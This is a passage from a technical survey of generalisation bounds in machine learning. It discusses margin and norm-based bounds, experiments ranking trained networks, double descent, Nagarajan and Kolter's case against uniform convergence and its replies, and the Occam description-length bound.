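The middle term comes from Rademacher complexity, the average best match between scores and random labels, which is at most $BR/\sqrt m$ by the coin-flip argument. To turn scores into errors, the proof uses a loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$. The loss falls at rate $1/\gamma$, which introduces the margin into the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the general form, with some measure of the size of the weights in place of $BR$.

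With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap between true error and margin error is 0.11 if $BR/\gamma=10$ and 0.91 if $BR/\gamma=100$, regardless of the number of coordinates. The bound requires us to fix $B$ in advance, but structural risk minimisation over the classes $B=1,2,4,8,\dots$ removes this restriction. This at most doubles the middle term and adds a small extra term.

Unlike the VC bound, this bound can take different values for correct and random labels. If a classifier fits $m$ random labels with margin $\gamma$, the inequality above gives $m\gamma\le BR\sqrt m$ for a typical labelling, up to a factor near 1. So $BR/\gamma$ is at least about $\sqrt m$, and the middle term is at least about 2, which makes the bound vacuous for random labels, as it should be. For correct labels, the bound can be small if a short weight vector fits them with margin $\gamma$.

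*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses the support vector machine to illustrate a strength and a peculiarity of norms. The support vector machine returns the shortest weight vector whose margins are all at least 1. If it predicts equally well as we add coordinates, the VC dimension can't explain why, but the norm may. Doubling the weights changes no labels, though, so the true error doesn't depend on the norm itself. The norm is informative only because this algorithm ties it to the data, and rescaling the weights after training breaks that link.

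### From linear classifiers to networks

Bartlett extended the idea to neural networks in a 1998 paper subtitled "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $A$. Each unit's sum is then a weighted average of the previous layer's outputs, some with their signs flipped, multiplied by at most $A$. An average of functions can't match random labels better than the best of those functions, so adding units doesn't raise the Rademacher complexity. Each layer multiplies it by a factor proportional to $A$.

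Bartlett's own proof used the fat-shattering dimension. For one hidden layer and $q$ input coordinates, the extra term is of order $A^3\sqrt{\ln(q)/m}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is about 0.1 for $A=2$ and about 12 for $A=10$. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, and usually grow with the number of weights too, because $A$ grows with that number.

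Later bounds replaced $A$ with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, define the spectral complexity of a ReLU network with $L$ layers as

$$C=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $b_i$ is the sum of the lengths of its units' weight vectors. If the inputs have typical length $r$, the bound on the true error is the training margin error plus a term of order $rC/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Later layers can magnify the resulting error by at most the product of their spectral norms.

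The margin needs this normalisation. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its margins by 1,024 but doesn't change its predicted labels. Nagarajan points out that a bound based on the margin alone would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) reaches a similar bound by limiting how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) builds on this approach. It starts from the standard version, in which the network has ReLU units, the weight changes are Gaussian noise, and the gap again depends on the ratio of spectral complexity to margin.

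Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet without any regularisation on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The weights kept growing throughout training, while the normalised margins levelled off, as the test error did. The normalised margins were also much larger on MNIST, an easier task, than on CIFAR-10. They were a poorer guide to difficulty on CIFAR-100, where correct labels gave margins about as small as random labels on CIFAR-10, even though a network can learn something from correct labels and nothing from random ones.

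### How large the bounds are

Bartlett and colleagues compared margin distributions and did not calculate a limit on the error. A rough calculation shows how large it would be. On an input of length $r$, a network without constants has a margin of at most $\sqrt2\,r\prod s_i$. Even with the largest possible margin, the main term is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

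before any constants or logarithms. Take a layer of 512 units with 512 inputs each, and random weight vectors of length 1. Then $b_i=512$ and $s_i$ is about 2. Two such layers bring the term to 2.3 at 50,000 examples, or 230%. Trained weights aren't random, but they would have to be far more concentrated in a few directions to make the bound useful.

In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis knew of no non-vacuous margin bound for deep networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, and adds that some can't be computed because they contain unknown constants or require inputs of limited size. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that the bounds also need the norms of the trained weights, which theory can't yet predict, so the bounds don't explain why training finds a network with small norms.

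A vacuous bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. Valle-Pérez and Louis propose seven criteria for judging bounds, and compare the main families by them:

| Criterion | VC bounds | Margin bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the difficulty of the data | No, same value for all data | Yes, higher for CIFAR-10 than MNIST and for corrupted labels |
| Follows the number of examples | No, real error falls at a different rate | Mixed, some bounds rise with more examples |
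| Follows changes of architecture | No, rises with the number of weights | Mixed, most rise with width and all with depth |
| Follows changes of training method | No | Mixed, often moves the wrong way |
| Below 100% | No | No |
| Easy to compute | Yes, approximately | Yes |
| Rigorous | Yes | Yes |

The clearest improvement is in the first row, which is the one the random-label experiment tests.

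### Ranking trained networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on image classifiers. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, dropout and learning rate, giving 2,187 networks. They trained each on CIFAR-10 to the same low training loss. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

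They then compared networks in pairs. A measure scores +1 for a pair if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if the order is reversed. The average score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one.

| Measure | All pairs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
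| VC dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. Dropout usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms.

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the results. It had a positive correlation for all seven settings, so the spectral bound's failure doesn't rule out every measure based on weights. Sharpness measures how small a worst-case change to the weights, relative to their size, can spoil the fit to the training data. Versions of it ranked the networks best, but Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that no rigorous theorem explains why.

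A measure's average score over all pairs of networks can hide its failures. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on network depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.36, about the same as the path norm. They therefore scored measures on each setting separately and averaged the results, which lowers the depth-only measure to 0.11 but the path norm only to 0.31.

Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst result. They varied width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples, and tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure always predicted the effect of at least one change wrongly, but most reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed, and none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

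Judging a measure by its worst case is demanding, and whether it is appropriate depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much data to collect can use a measure that fails when depth varies, as long as the architecture stays the same. A theory meant to explain why large networks generalise must also work when depth varies, because it has to explain the effect of size.

### Double descent

As models grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak at the smallest model that can fit the training data, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. A bound that rises with the number of weights can't reproduce the second fall. Dar and colleagues call the right definition of complexity for overparameterised models an open question.

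Adding a feature can also reduce the weight norm needed to fit the training data. Suppose two examples have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) and the targets +1 and −1. Only the weights (−19, 20) fit both exactly, and their squared length is 761. If the examples have a third feature with the values 1 and −1, the weights (0, 0, 1) also fit both exactly, and their squared length is 1.

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue on this basis that critics have misapplied VC theory. They estimate the VC dimension of a linear classifier with $N$ features as

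$$h=\min(\|w\|^2,N)+1,$$

which assumes that the training points lie within distance 1 of the origin. While the model is small, $N$ limits $h$. Once the model is large enough for the norm to fall, $\|w\|^2$ does. They put $h$ into a bound of Vapnik's that becomes, for zero training error,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{3h}{m}\Big(\ln\frac mh+1\Big).$$

They prefer this bound because it shrinks roughly like $h/m$ rather than $\sqrt{h/m}$. For $h/m=0.1$, they compare an excess error of about 10% with one of about 33%. But those figures omit the constant and the logarithm, and their full formula gives 99%.

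Their main experiment separated the handwritten digits 5 and 8 with 800 training images. They passed each image through $N$ random ReLU features and trained a linear classifier on these features. With least squares, the test error and the estimated bound both peaked near $N=800$, where the number of features equals the number of training examples. At $N=2{,}000$ the squared norm was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. The formula with $h=3.3$ gives 8%, a far better estimate than any bound based on the number of features could give. They obtained similar curves for other pairs of image classes and for recordings of epileptic seizures.

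Lee and Cherkassky also flipped some of the training labels. As the noise increased, the norm rose and the second descent became flatter, until the best small model beat the large ones. They suspect that large networks owe their success to large, clean datasets.

These results show that the norm follows the test error, but they are weak evidence that VC theory guarantees it:

- The theory's worst-case constants are 4 and 2. Lee and Cherkassky replaced them with 3 and 1 because these fitted several datasets. No theorem covers that choice. Another choice, 1 and 1, fitted clean data better but fell below the actual error on noisy data, so it was not an upper limit at all.
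- They rescaled the features to lie between −1 and 1. A vector of 2,000 such features can be up to 45 long, not 1. Unless the vectors were much shorter than that, the estimate of $h$ should be multiplied by their squared length, which could make the bound vacuous.
- The quantity $\|w\|^2$ limits the fat-shattering dimension at margin 1, as they acknowledge. The VC dimension in the sense of shattering is still determined by $N$, so critics who call the VC bound vacuous for these models are right.
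- For networks that also train their hidden layers, they assume that the squared norm of the output layer can stand in for the VC dimension. They restrict this to wide networks, nearly zero training error and classes that are easy to separate.

The experiments therefore support bounds based on norms and margins more than they support the original VC bound.

### Geometry of the data and of training

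Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, bound the average squared error on a test set by how far each test example lies from the closest training example. They measure this distance after the network's first layer and include the difference in labels. The later layers affect the bound only through how much they can magnify distances. When there are no more training examples than input coordinates, and no layer is wider than the one before it, the paper constructs weights that fit the data exactly and do not magnify distances, so the bound is the same at every depth and width.

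On MNIST, with 20 to 200 training examples and 20 test examples, the bound was on average 1.22 times the actual error for the constructed networks and 34.5 times the error for networks trained in the usual way from random weights. The bound uses the test examples and their labels, so anyone who can compute it could measure the test error directly. It covers only the test set, so it needs no assumption that training and test data come from the same source.

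Other work looks at the path that the weights take during training. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have the form

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the path}+\text{dependence on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The complexity can be a fractal dimension, or a sum based on the lengths of the links in the shortest network joining the points on the path. The second term plays the same role as the penalty in structural risk minimisation, because the data determine the path. Leroux and colleagues call this term intractable for the training algorithms used in practice. The newest bounds remove it by assuming that training is stable, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the losses along the path only slightly. They also assume that the loss is bounded and changes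 smoothly enough with the weights, so their guarantees apply only to training runs that meet these conditions.

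## Whether any uniform convergence bound can work

Bounds based on margins and weight norms use some property of the trained network to place it in a small class, then apply uniform convergence to that class. These bounds are too large to be useful, perhaps only because nobody has found the right property. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that for some learning problems no property would give a useful bound, because even the smallest class that could contain the trained classifier gives a bound close to 100%.

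### Bounds that grow with the sample

Their argument starts from an experiment. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on samples of different sizes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, here with one example per batch. They stopped once a network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

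The test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, while the norm-based bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, rose in proportion to $m^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, the test error fell by about 70% and the bounds became 6.6 times larger. The bounds rose because the norms in their numerators together grew faster than the $\sqrt m$ they divide by. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. The VC bound for a fixed architecture is enormous, but it shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt m$.

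The growth depends on the setting. The table shows how the bounds change when the sample becomes 16 times larger:

| Setting | Growth rate of the bounds | Effect of 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | $m^{0.68}$ | 6.6 times larger |
| Width 128 | $m^{0.94}$ | 14 times larger |
| Width 2,000 | $m^{0.79}$ | 9 times larger |
| Width 1,024, batch size 32 | $m^{-0.23}$ | 47% smaller |
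| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $m^{-0.066}$ | 17% smaller |

With batches of 32, the bounds did fall as the sample size grew, though the test error fell by about 70% over the same range. With the sample size fixed at 16,384 examples, larger batches made the bounds about a hundred times smaller, while the test error rose slightly.

Large weights did not indicate a bad classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights, each network on its own independent sample. The two sets of final weights were further apart when the samples were larger, but every network on the straight line between them had the same test error.

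### The smallest possible class

The experiment is evidence against particular norms, but somebody might still find a better measure. To rule that out for a given problem, Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the tightest bound that uniform convergence could give. They made the class as small as possible by leaving out classifiers that the algorithm never returns.

Choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$. Let the class contain only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on samples in the collection, and write $h_{\tilde S}$ for the one it returns on $\tilde S$. The uniform convergence bound for this class is

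$$\sup_{S,\,\tilde S\in\mathcal S}\big|L_D(h_{\tilde S})-L_S(h_{\tilde S})\big|,$$

and the tightest bound uses whichever collection makes this value smallest. An even smaller class would leave out classifiers that the algorithm might return, so its bound would not cover the algorithm.

The formula compares every classifier with every sample in the collection, including samples on which the algorithm did not train it. Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the consequence with an artificial learner. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The learner returns the correct rule, except that for each training input $x$ it gives the wrong label to $-x$. A new input equals one of these points with probability zero, so both the true error and the training error are zero.

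Replacing every training input $x$ with $-x$, correctly labelled, gives a mirrored sample that is exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. To avoid containing both samples of any such pair, the collection $\mathcal S$ would have to exclude one sample from every pair, which is half of all samples by probability. With $\delta=0.05$ it can exclude only 5%, so it must contain both samples of some pair. The tightest bound is therefore 100%, even though the learner makes no mistakes.

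### A linear classifier that stores noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's main theorem applies the same idea to a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The coordinates of the noise $z$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $z$ is about 32.

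The weights start at zero, and training adds $y_i$ times the $i$-th input to them for each example. After $m$ examples, the signal weights are $2mu$ and the noise weights are $\sum_i y_iz_i$. The margin on an example with label $y$ and noise $z$ is then

$$y(2mu\cdot 2yu)+y\,z\cdot\sum_{i=1}^m y_iz_i=4+y\,z\cdot\sum_{i=1}^m y_iz_i,$$

because $u\cdot u=1/m$.

For a training example, the sum includes its own noise vector, which contributes $z\cdot z\approx32$. The other vectors contribute a random amount with variance $1024m/D$, so its standard deviation is 1 when $D=1024m$. For a new example, the sum contains only this random amount.

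| Example | Signal | Stored noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training sample | 4 | +32 | 36 ± 1 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 4 ± 1 |
| From the training sample, noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier fits every training example. It gets a new example wrong only when the random part falls at least four standard deviations below its mean, so the true error is about 0.003%. But if we replace each $z_i$ in the training sample with $-z_i$ and keep the labels and signals, the classifier gets every example in the sample wrong. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a change of sign, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. The pairing argument then shows that the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 99.997%.

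Nearly every classifier that the algorithm returns has a true error of about 0.003%, so removing bad classifiers from the class can't improve the bound. In general, for any $\epsilon>0$ and $\delta\le1/4$, the theorem gives a generalisation gap of at most $\epsilon$ and a tightest bound of at least $1-\epsilon$ once $D$ is large enough. The required $D$ grows like the larger of $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The proof's constants require more than 10,000 noise coordinates per example at $m=1{,}000$, but the calculation above shows that 1,024 are enough.

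The margin bound for linear classifiers also fails here. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the smallest margin on 1,000 training examples is about 33. The main term $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ is therefore about 2, or 200%, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds with a separate value for each classifier also fail on most samples.

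The example differs from real learning in that, with $D$ fixed, more data makes the classifier worse, because each training example adds noise to the weights. If the signal's contribution stays at 4, quadrupling the sample doubles the random part and raises the true error from 0.003% to 2.3%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this a minor artefact. They argue that if the learner also had to estimate the boundary between the classes, the estimation error would dominate when $D$ is large and would fall with more data.

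### Two spheres

They then looked for the same effect in a neural network. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates and lay on two spheres around the origin, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on samples of $m$ examples, with $m$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

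The reversed sample moves each training input straight onto the other sphere and gives it that sphere's label. The inputs are uniform on each sphere, so this sample is as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even when the sample had about 60,000 points. Plots show that the decision boundary bulges past the other sphere near a training input, so the network gives the moved input its old label. Near a test input, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

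The argument no longer applies when the outer sphere has radius 2, because the network then classifies both the test data and the reversed sample perfectly. The effect also weakens when the sample becomes too large for the network.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally gives deep networks a decision boundary that is simple overall but has small irregularities that depend on the sample. The result on spheres supports this for one artificial task. For photographs, there is no obvious way to alter a training set so that the altered set is equally likely and the network misclassifies all of it, so their method doesn't test the conjecture on the data people care about.

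### One-sided bounds

In these examples, a good classifier looks bad on some other sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that a bound meant to guarantee accuracy only has to rule out a bad classifier looking good on its training sample. The tightest bound is *two-sided* because the absolute value in its formula covers both cases. A *one-sided* bound limits only $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$.

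The linear classifier example does not rule out one-sided bounds. We can choose the collection $\mathcal S$ so that every classifier in the class has a true error of about 0.003%. The difference $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$ is then at most about 0.003% on every sample, because training error is never negative. The same reasoning applies to any algorithm that fits its training data and usually has a small true error, so no counterexample of this type can exist for one-sided bounds. But the reasoning assumes the small true error that a bound is supposed to prove, so it doesn't show how to derive a useful one-sided bound.

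Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this restriction, but reply that existing techniques bound deviations in both directions and that it is hard to make any of them purely one-sided. For example, the one-sided VC inequality is hardly any tighter than the two-sided version, because the proof treats both directions alike.

They also extend the theorem to PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern classifiers drawn at random from a distribution, once these are converted into bounds for a single classifier. For one of the two standard conversions, their result shows only that the bound is at least about 22%. A bound of 22% would be very loose for an error of 0.003%, but not vacuous.

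The theorem's settings are also artificial, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Summaries tend to drop such qualifications. In the abstract of his thesis, Nagarajan writes that "any" uniform convergence bound is vacuous in some example settings, without the word "two-sided". Concluding that uniform convergence can't explain why image classifiers generalise would overstate the result further. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite both negative and encouraging results, and write that the question "remains unclear after much investigation".

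### Substitute classifiers

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with only a few weights, for which uniform convergence gives a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound doesn't explain why the *original* classifier generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer that it can explain part of it. For the learned classifier $h$ and any substitute $q$, the average gap splits into three parts:

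$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_S(h)]=\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_D(q)]+\mathbb E[L_D(q)-L_S(q)]+\mathbb E[L_S(q)-L_S(h)].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part, the substitute's gap. The other two parts measure how much the true error and the training error change when $q$ replaces $h$, and need separate arguments. If $q$ is the linear classifier without its noise weights, both of its errors are zero, so the whole gap of 0.003% comes from the difference in true error between $h$ and $q$, which we can calculate directly.

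Negrea and colleagues demonstrate the method on a version of the mirror-image learner. Each input is a string of bits, and the learner is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. A two-sided bound for its class is close to 100%. The substitute replaces the first $k$ bits of every training input with random bits, redrawn each time it classifies an input. On a flipped training input, the redrawn bits match only about once in $2^k$ tries, so the substitute nearly always classifies it correctly.

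For 10,000 examples of 100 bits each, the bound on the average gap is about 14% if the substitute forgets 20 bits and about 0.013% if it forgets 30. The actual error is below $10^{-26}$. The bound is much better than 100%, but the learner has the correct rule built into it, so the example tests the method of proof and has little to do with how learning succeeds.

A useful substitute keeps some, but not all, of the information in the sample. Keeping all of it gives back the original classifier, so the problem is as hard as before, while a substitute that keeps none no longer depends on the data, and the equation merely restates the quantity it was meant to bound. Negrea and colleagues give a general recipe for building a useful substitute: keep part of the information in the sample and redraw the rest at random, as in this example. One still has to choose which part to keep.

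### Fitting noise in regression

Their other example is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the smallest-norm solution can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as the best rule. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, this solution has zero training error and a true error close to $\sigma^2$, so the gap between them is about $\sigma^2$. Keeping the inputs and reversing the noise in every label gives an equally likely sample. On that sample the original solution misses each label by twice the noise, so its average squared error is about $4\sigma^2$, and the gap from its true error is about $3\sigma^2$.

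Negrea and colleagues prove that two-sided uniform convergence fails as a result. For any class that contains the solution with probability above two thirds, the expected largest gap between training and true error exceeds $1.5\sigma^2$ at arbitrarily large sample sizes. A bound that keeps exceeding $1.5\sigma^2$ can't show that the true error approaches $\sigma^2$.

The substitute is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is about $\sigma^2$, which accounts for nearly all of the original solution's generalization gap. The gap between training and test error is uniformly small over the class of possible substitutes, and a separate result of Bartlett and colleagues bounds how much fitting the noise increases error on new inputs.

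Negrea and colleagues first claimed that this method worked under weaker conditions than Bartlett and colleagues had needed. Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version assumes the same conditions as Bartlett and colleagues and gives essentially the same bound. The method therefore gives a new proof of a known result. Computing the substitute would require the noiseless labels, which are not available in practice.

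### Uniform convergence over perfect fits

Another reply keeps the learned predictor but requires the bound to cover fewer cases. In 2020, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed comparing training and true error only for predictors with zero training error. The reversed sample then no longer breaks the bound, because the learned predictor doesn't fit that sample. Blumer and colleagues' 1989 bound for zero training error already had this form, but its use with noisy labels, where even the best possible predictor has an error of $\sigma^2$, was new. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for further regression problems where learning succeeds and uniform convergence fails.

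The earlier regression example, with one strong coordinate and $p$ irrelevant weak ones of variance $v$, shows how this can work. Let $B^2$ be the squared length of any weights that fit all $m$ examples exactly, and let $e_i$ be the amount by which the strong coordinate alone misses the $i$-th target. The weights on the weak coordinates must make up these differences.

The weak parts of the training inputs are nearly at right angles, and each has squared length of about $pv$. Making up the differences therefore takes weak weights with a squared length of at least about $\sum_i e_i^2/(pv)$, so

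$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e_i^2\lesssim\frac{B^2\,pv}{m}.$$

The left side is the training error of a single-weight predictor, which by the ordinary theory is close to that predictor's true error. If $v$ is tiny, the weak weights hardly affect predictions on new inputs. Every perfect fit with squared length $B^2$ therefore has a true error of at most about $B^2pv/m$.

With $m=1{,}000$, ten million weak coordinates of total variance 10, a strong weight of 1 and $\sigma^2=1$, the smallest-norm solution has $B^2\approx101$. The bound is about 1.01, and the true error is about 1.00. Doubling the bound's constant would raise it to about 2.02, which is useless because always predicting zero gives an error of 2. Most norm-based bounds have constants that are unspecified or larger than necessary, so they can't be used to settle a case like this.

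Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a limit of this kind holds for low-norm perfect fits in general. Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proved it in 2021 for regression with Gaussian inputs, and used it to recover Bartlett and colleagues' result that fitting noise can be harmless. Uniform convergence can therefore explain how a predictor memorises noise and still generalises, at least for linear models with Gaussian data. The proof relies on the Gaussian assumption and does not cover deep networks.

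### Bounds that depend only on the learned model

The Gaussian assumption is necessary. Bartlett and Long consider any bound that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples $m$ and $\delta$, however it is proved. The bound must hold for a broad range of distributions and must not become much worse when the sample grows to at most twice its size. For smallest-norm linear regression, they prove that every such bound is sometimes far too large. For some Gaussian input distributions, the error approaches the best possible error at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$, but at most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least $1/2$.

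The proof compares two situations in which the algorithm returns the same predictor. In the first, a list of 10,000 inputs is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and all training and test data come from that list with fresh noise in each label. A sample of 10,000 examples contains about 6,300 different inputs, of which about 3,700 appear exactly once. On those 3,700, the predictor repeats the one noisy label in the sample, so its average squared error there is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the best predictor. Its overall error therefore exceeds the best possible by at least $0.37\sigma^2$.

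Now suppose 6,300 examples are drawn directly from the Gaussian distribution, so that no input repeats, with the noise adjusted to match the averaged labels of repeated inputs in the list. The smallest-norm solution depends on repeated examples only through the average of their labels, so the predictor has the same distribution as before. But new inputs now never coincide with training inputs, and the fitted noise does almost no harm.

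A bound valid for the list has to be large for this predictor at 10,000 examples. Because of the condition on growing samples, it can't be much smaller at 6,300, so it is also large in the harmless case. Koehler and colleagues' bound avoids the problem because it isn't guaranteed to hold for inputs from a finite list. A bound that used the training sample would avoid it too, since the sample from the list contains thousands of repeated inputs and the Gaussian sample contains none. Bartlett and Long's theorem doesn't cover such bounds.

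### Bounds without assumptions about the distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a bound computed from the training sample and the returned classifier can be *uniformly tight*, which means close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

Suppose $C(h,S)$ is always an upper bound on the true error of a classifier $h$ that fits the sample $S$. Consider a learner that picks the classifier with the smallest $C$ among those in $H$ that fit $S$. The correct classifier $h^*$ also fits $S$, so the learner's true error is at most $C(h^*,S)$.

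With $d$ equally likely shattered points and $d/2$ examples, the no-free-lunch argument shows that every learner has an expected error of at least 30% for some labelling of the points. For the $h^*$ that gives this labelling, $C(h^*,S)$ must therefore average at least 30%. An algorithm that always returned this $h^*$ would make no mistakes, but its bound would still average at least 30%.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that such failures are common. If the sample has at most $d/2$ examples, any estimate of the true error based on the sample and the returned classifier can be off by about one eighth or more. This happens for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider. If the Inception network's VC dimension is about equal to its number of weights, 1.6 million, then 50,000 images are far fewer than $d/2$.

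An estimate that uses knowledge of the algorithm can do better, but it can still be badly wrong. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits of the input is odd. A small sample may fit many parity functions, and an algorithm that learns well must prefer some of them. If the correct function is the preferred one, the error is zero. If the correct function is another one that fits the sample, the algorithm returns the same answer and the error is 50%, because two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. Any single estimate is therefore wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

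Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimate can be accurate to within 25 points for an algorithm that learns a suitable set of parity functions. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the figure is 45 points. More generally, they show that an algorithm that performs well on a rich enough class of problems can't have a bound that is tight on all of them.

These theorems concern tightness, but a loose bound can still be useful. In the shattered-points example, an upper bound of 30% on the error is informative for two equally common classes even when the true error is zero. In these theorems, a setting is overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from a sample of the given size, whereas the usual definition depends on the number of weights. Gastpar and colleagues argue that their theorem covers margin and norm bounds for large networks, but acknowledge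 that other researchers disagree. They recommend proving bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

That requires an assumption about the distribution, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask where it could come from. In one of their examples, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19. The training data map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The class of functions $a_1x+a_0$ and the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ each have 361 members, and one member of each fits the data. The one from the first class is $x$, which sends 0 to 0, while the one from the second sends 0 to 9.

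The finite-class bound is the same for both classes if somebody fixed them before seeing the data. Uniform convergence can then guarantee that training error is close to true error in either class, but it gives no reason to expect a low training error in one and not the other. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience can't justify choosing one class over the other without a prior assumption, because applying lessons from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem. They propose favouring predictions that a short program can produce from the information the learner already has.

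## Bounds based on description length

Structural risk minimisation divides the failure probability $\delta$ among classes of classifiers, and a class with a larger share gets a tighter bound. The same method can divide $\delta$ among individual classifiers. The shares are fixed before the data are seen, and a natural choice is to give larger shares to classifiers with shorter descriptions. The bound then depends on which classifier training returns, so it can be small for a network trained on correct labels and large for the same architecture trained on random labels.

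### The Occam bound

We first choose a language, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into classifiers. A file format for network weights is one example. No valid string may be the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a description stops. Under this condition, the sum of $2^{-K}$ over all valid strings, where $K$ is each string's length in bits, is at most 1. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the results spell a valid string. Each valid string of $K$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-K}$, and at most one can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

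Let $K(h)$ be the length of the shortest description of $h$, and give $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a fixed classifier exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the share and applying the union bound shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier with a description satisfies

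$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This is the Occam bound, named after "Occam's razor", a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. The bound doesn't depend on the VC dimension, so it holds even for a class that can shatter sets of every size.

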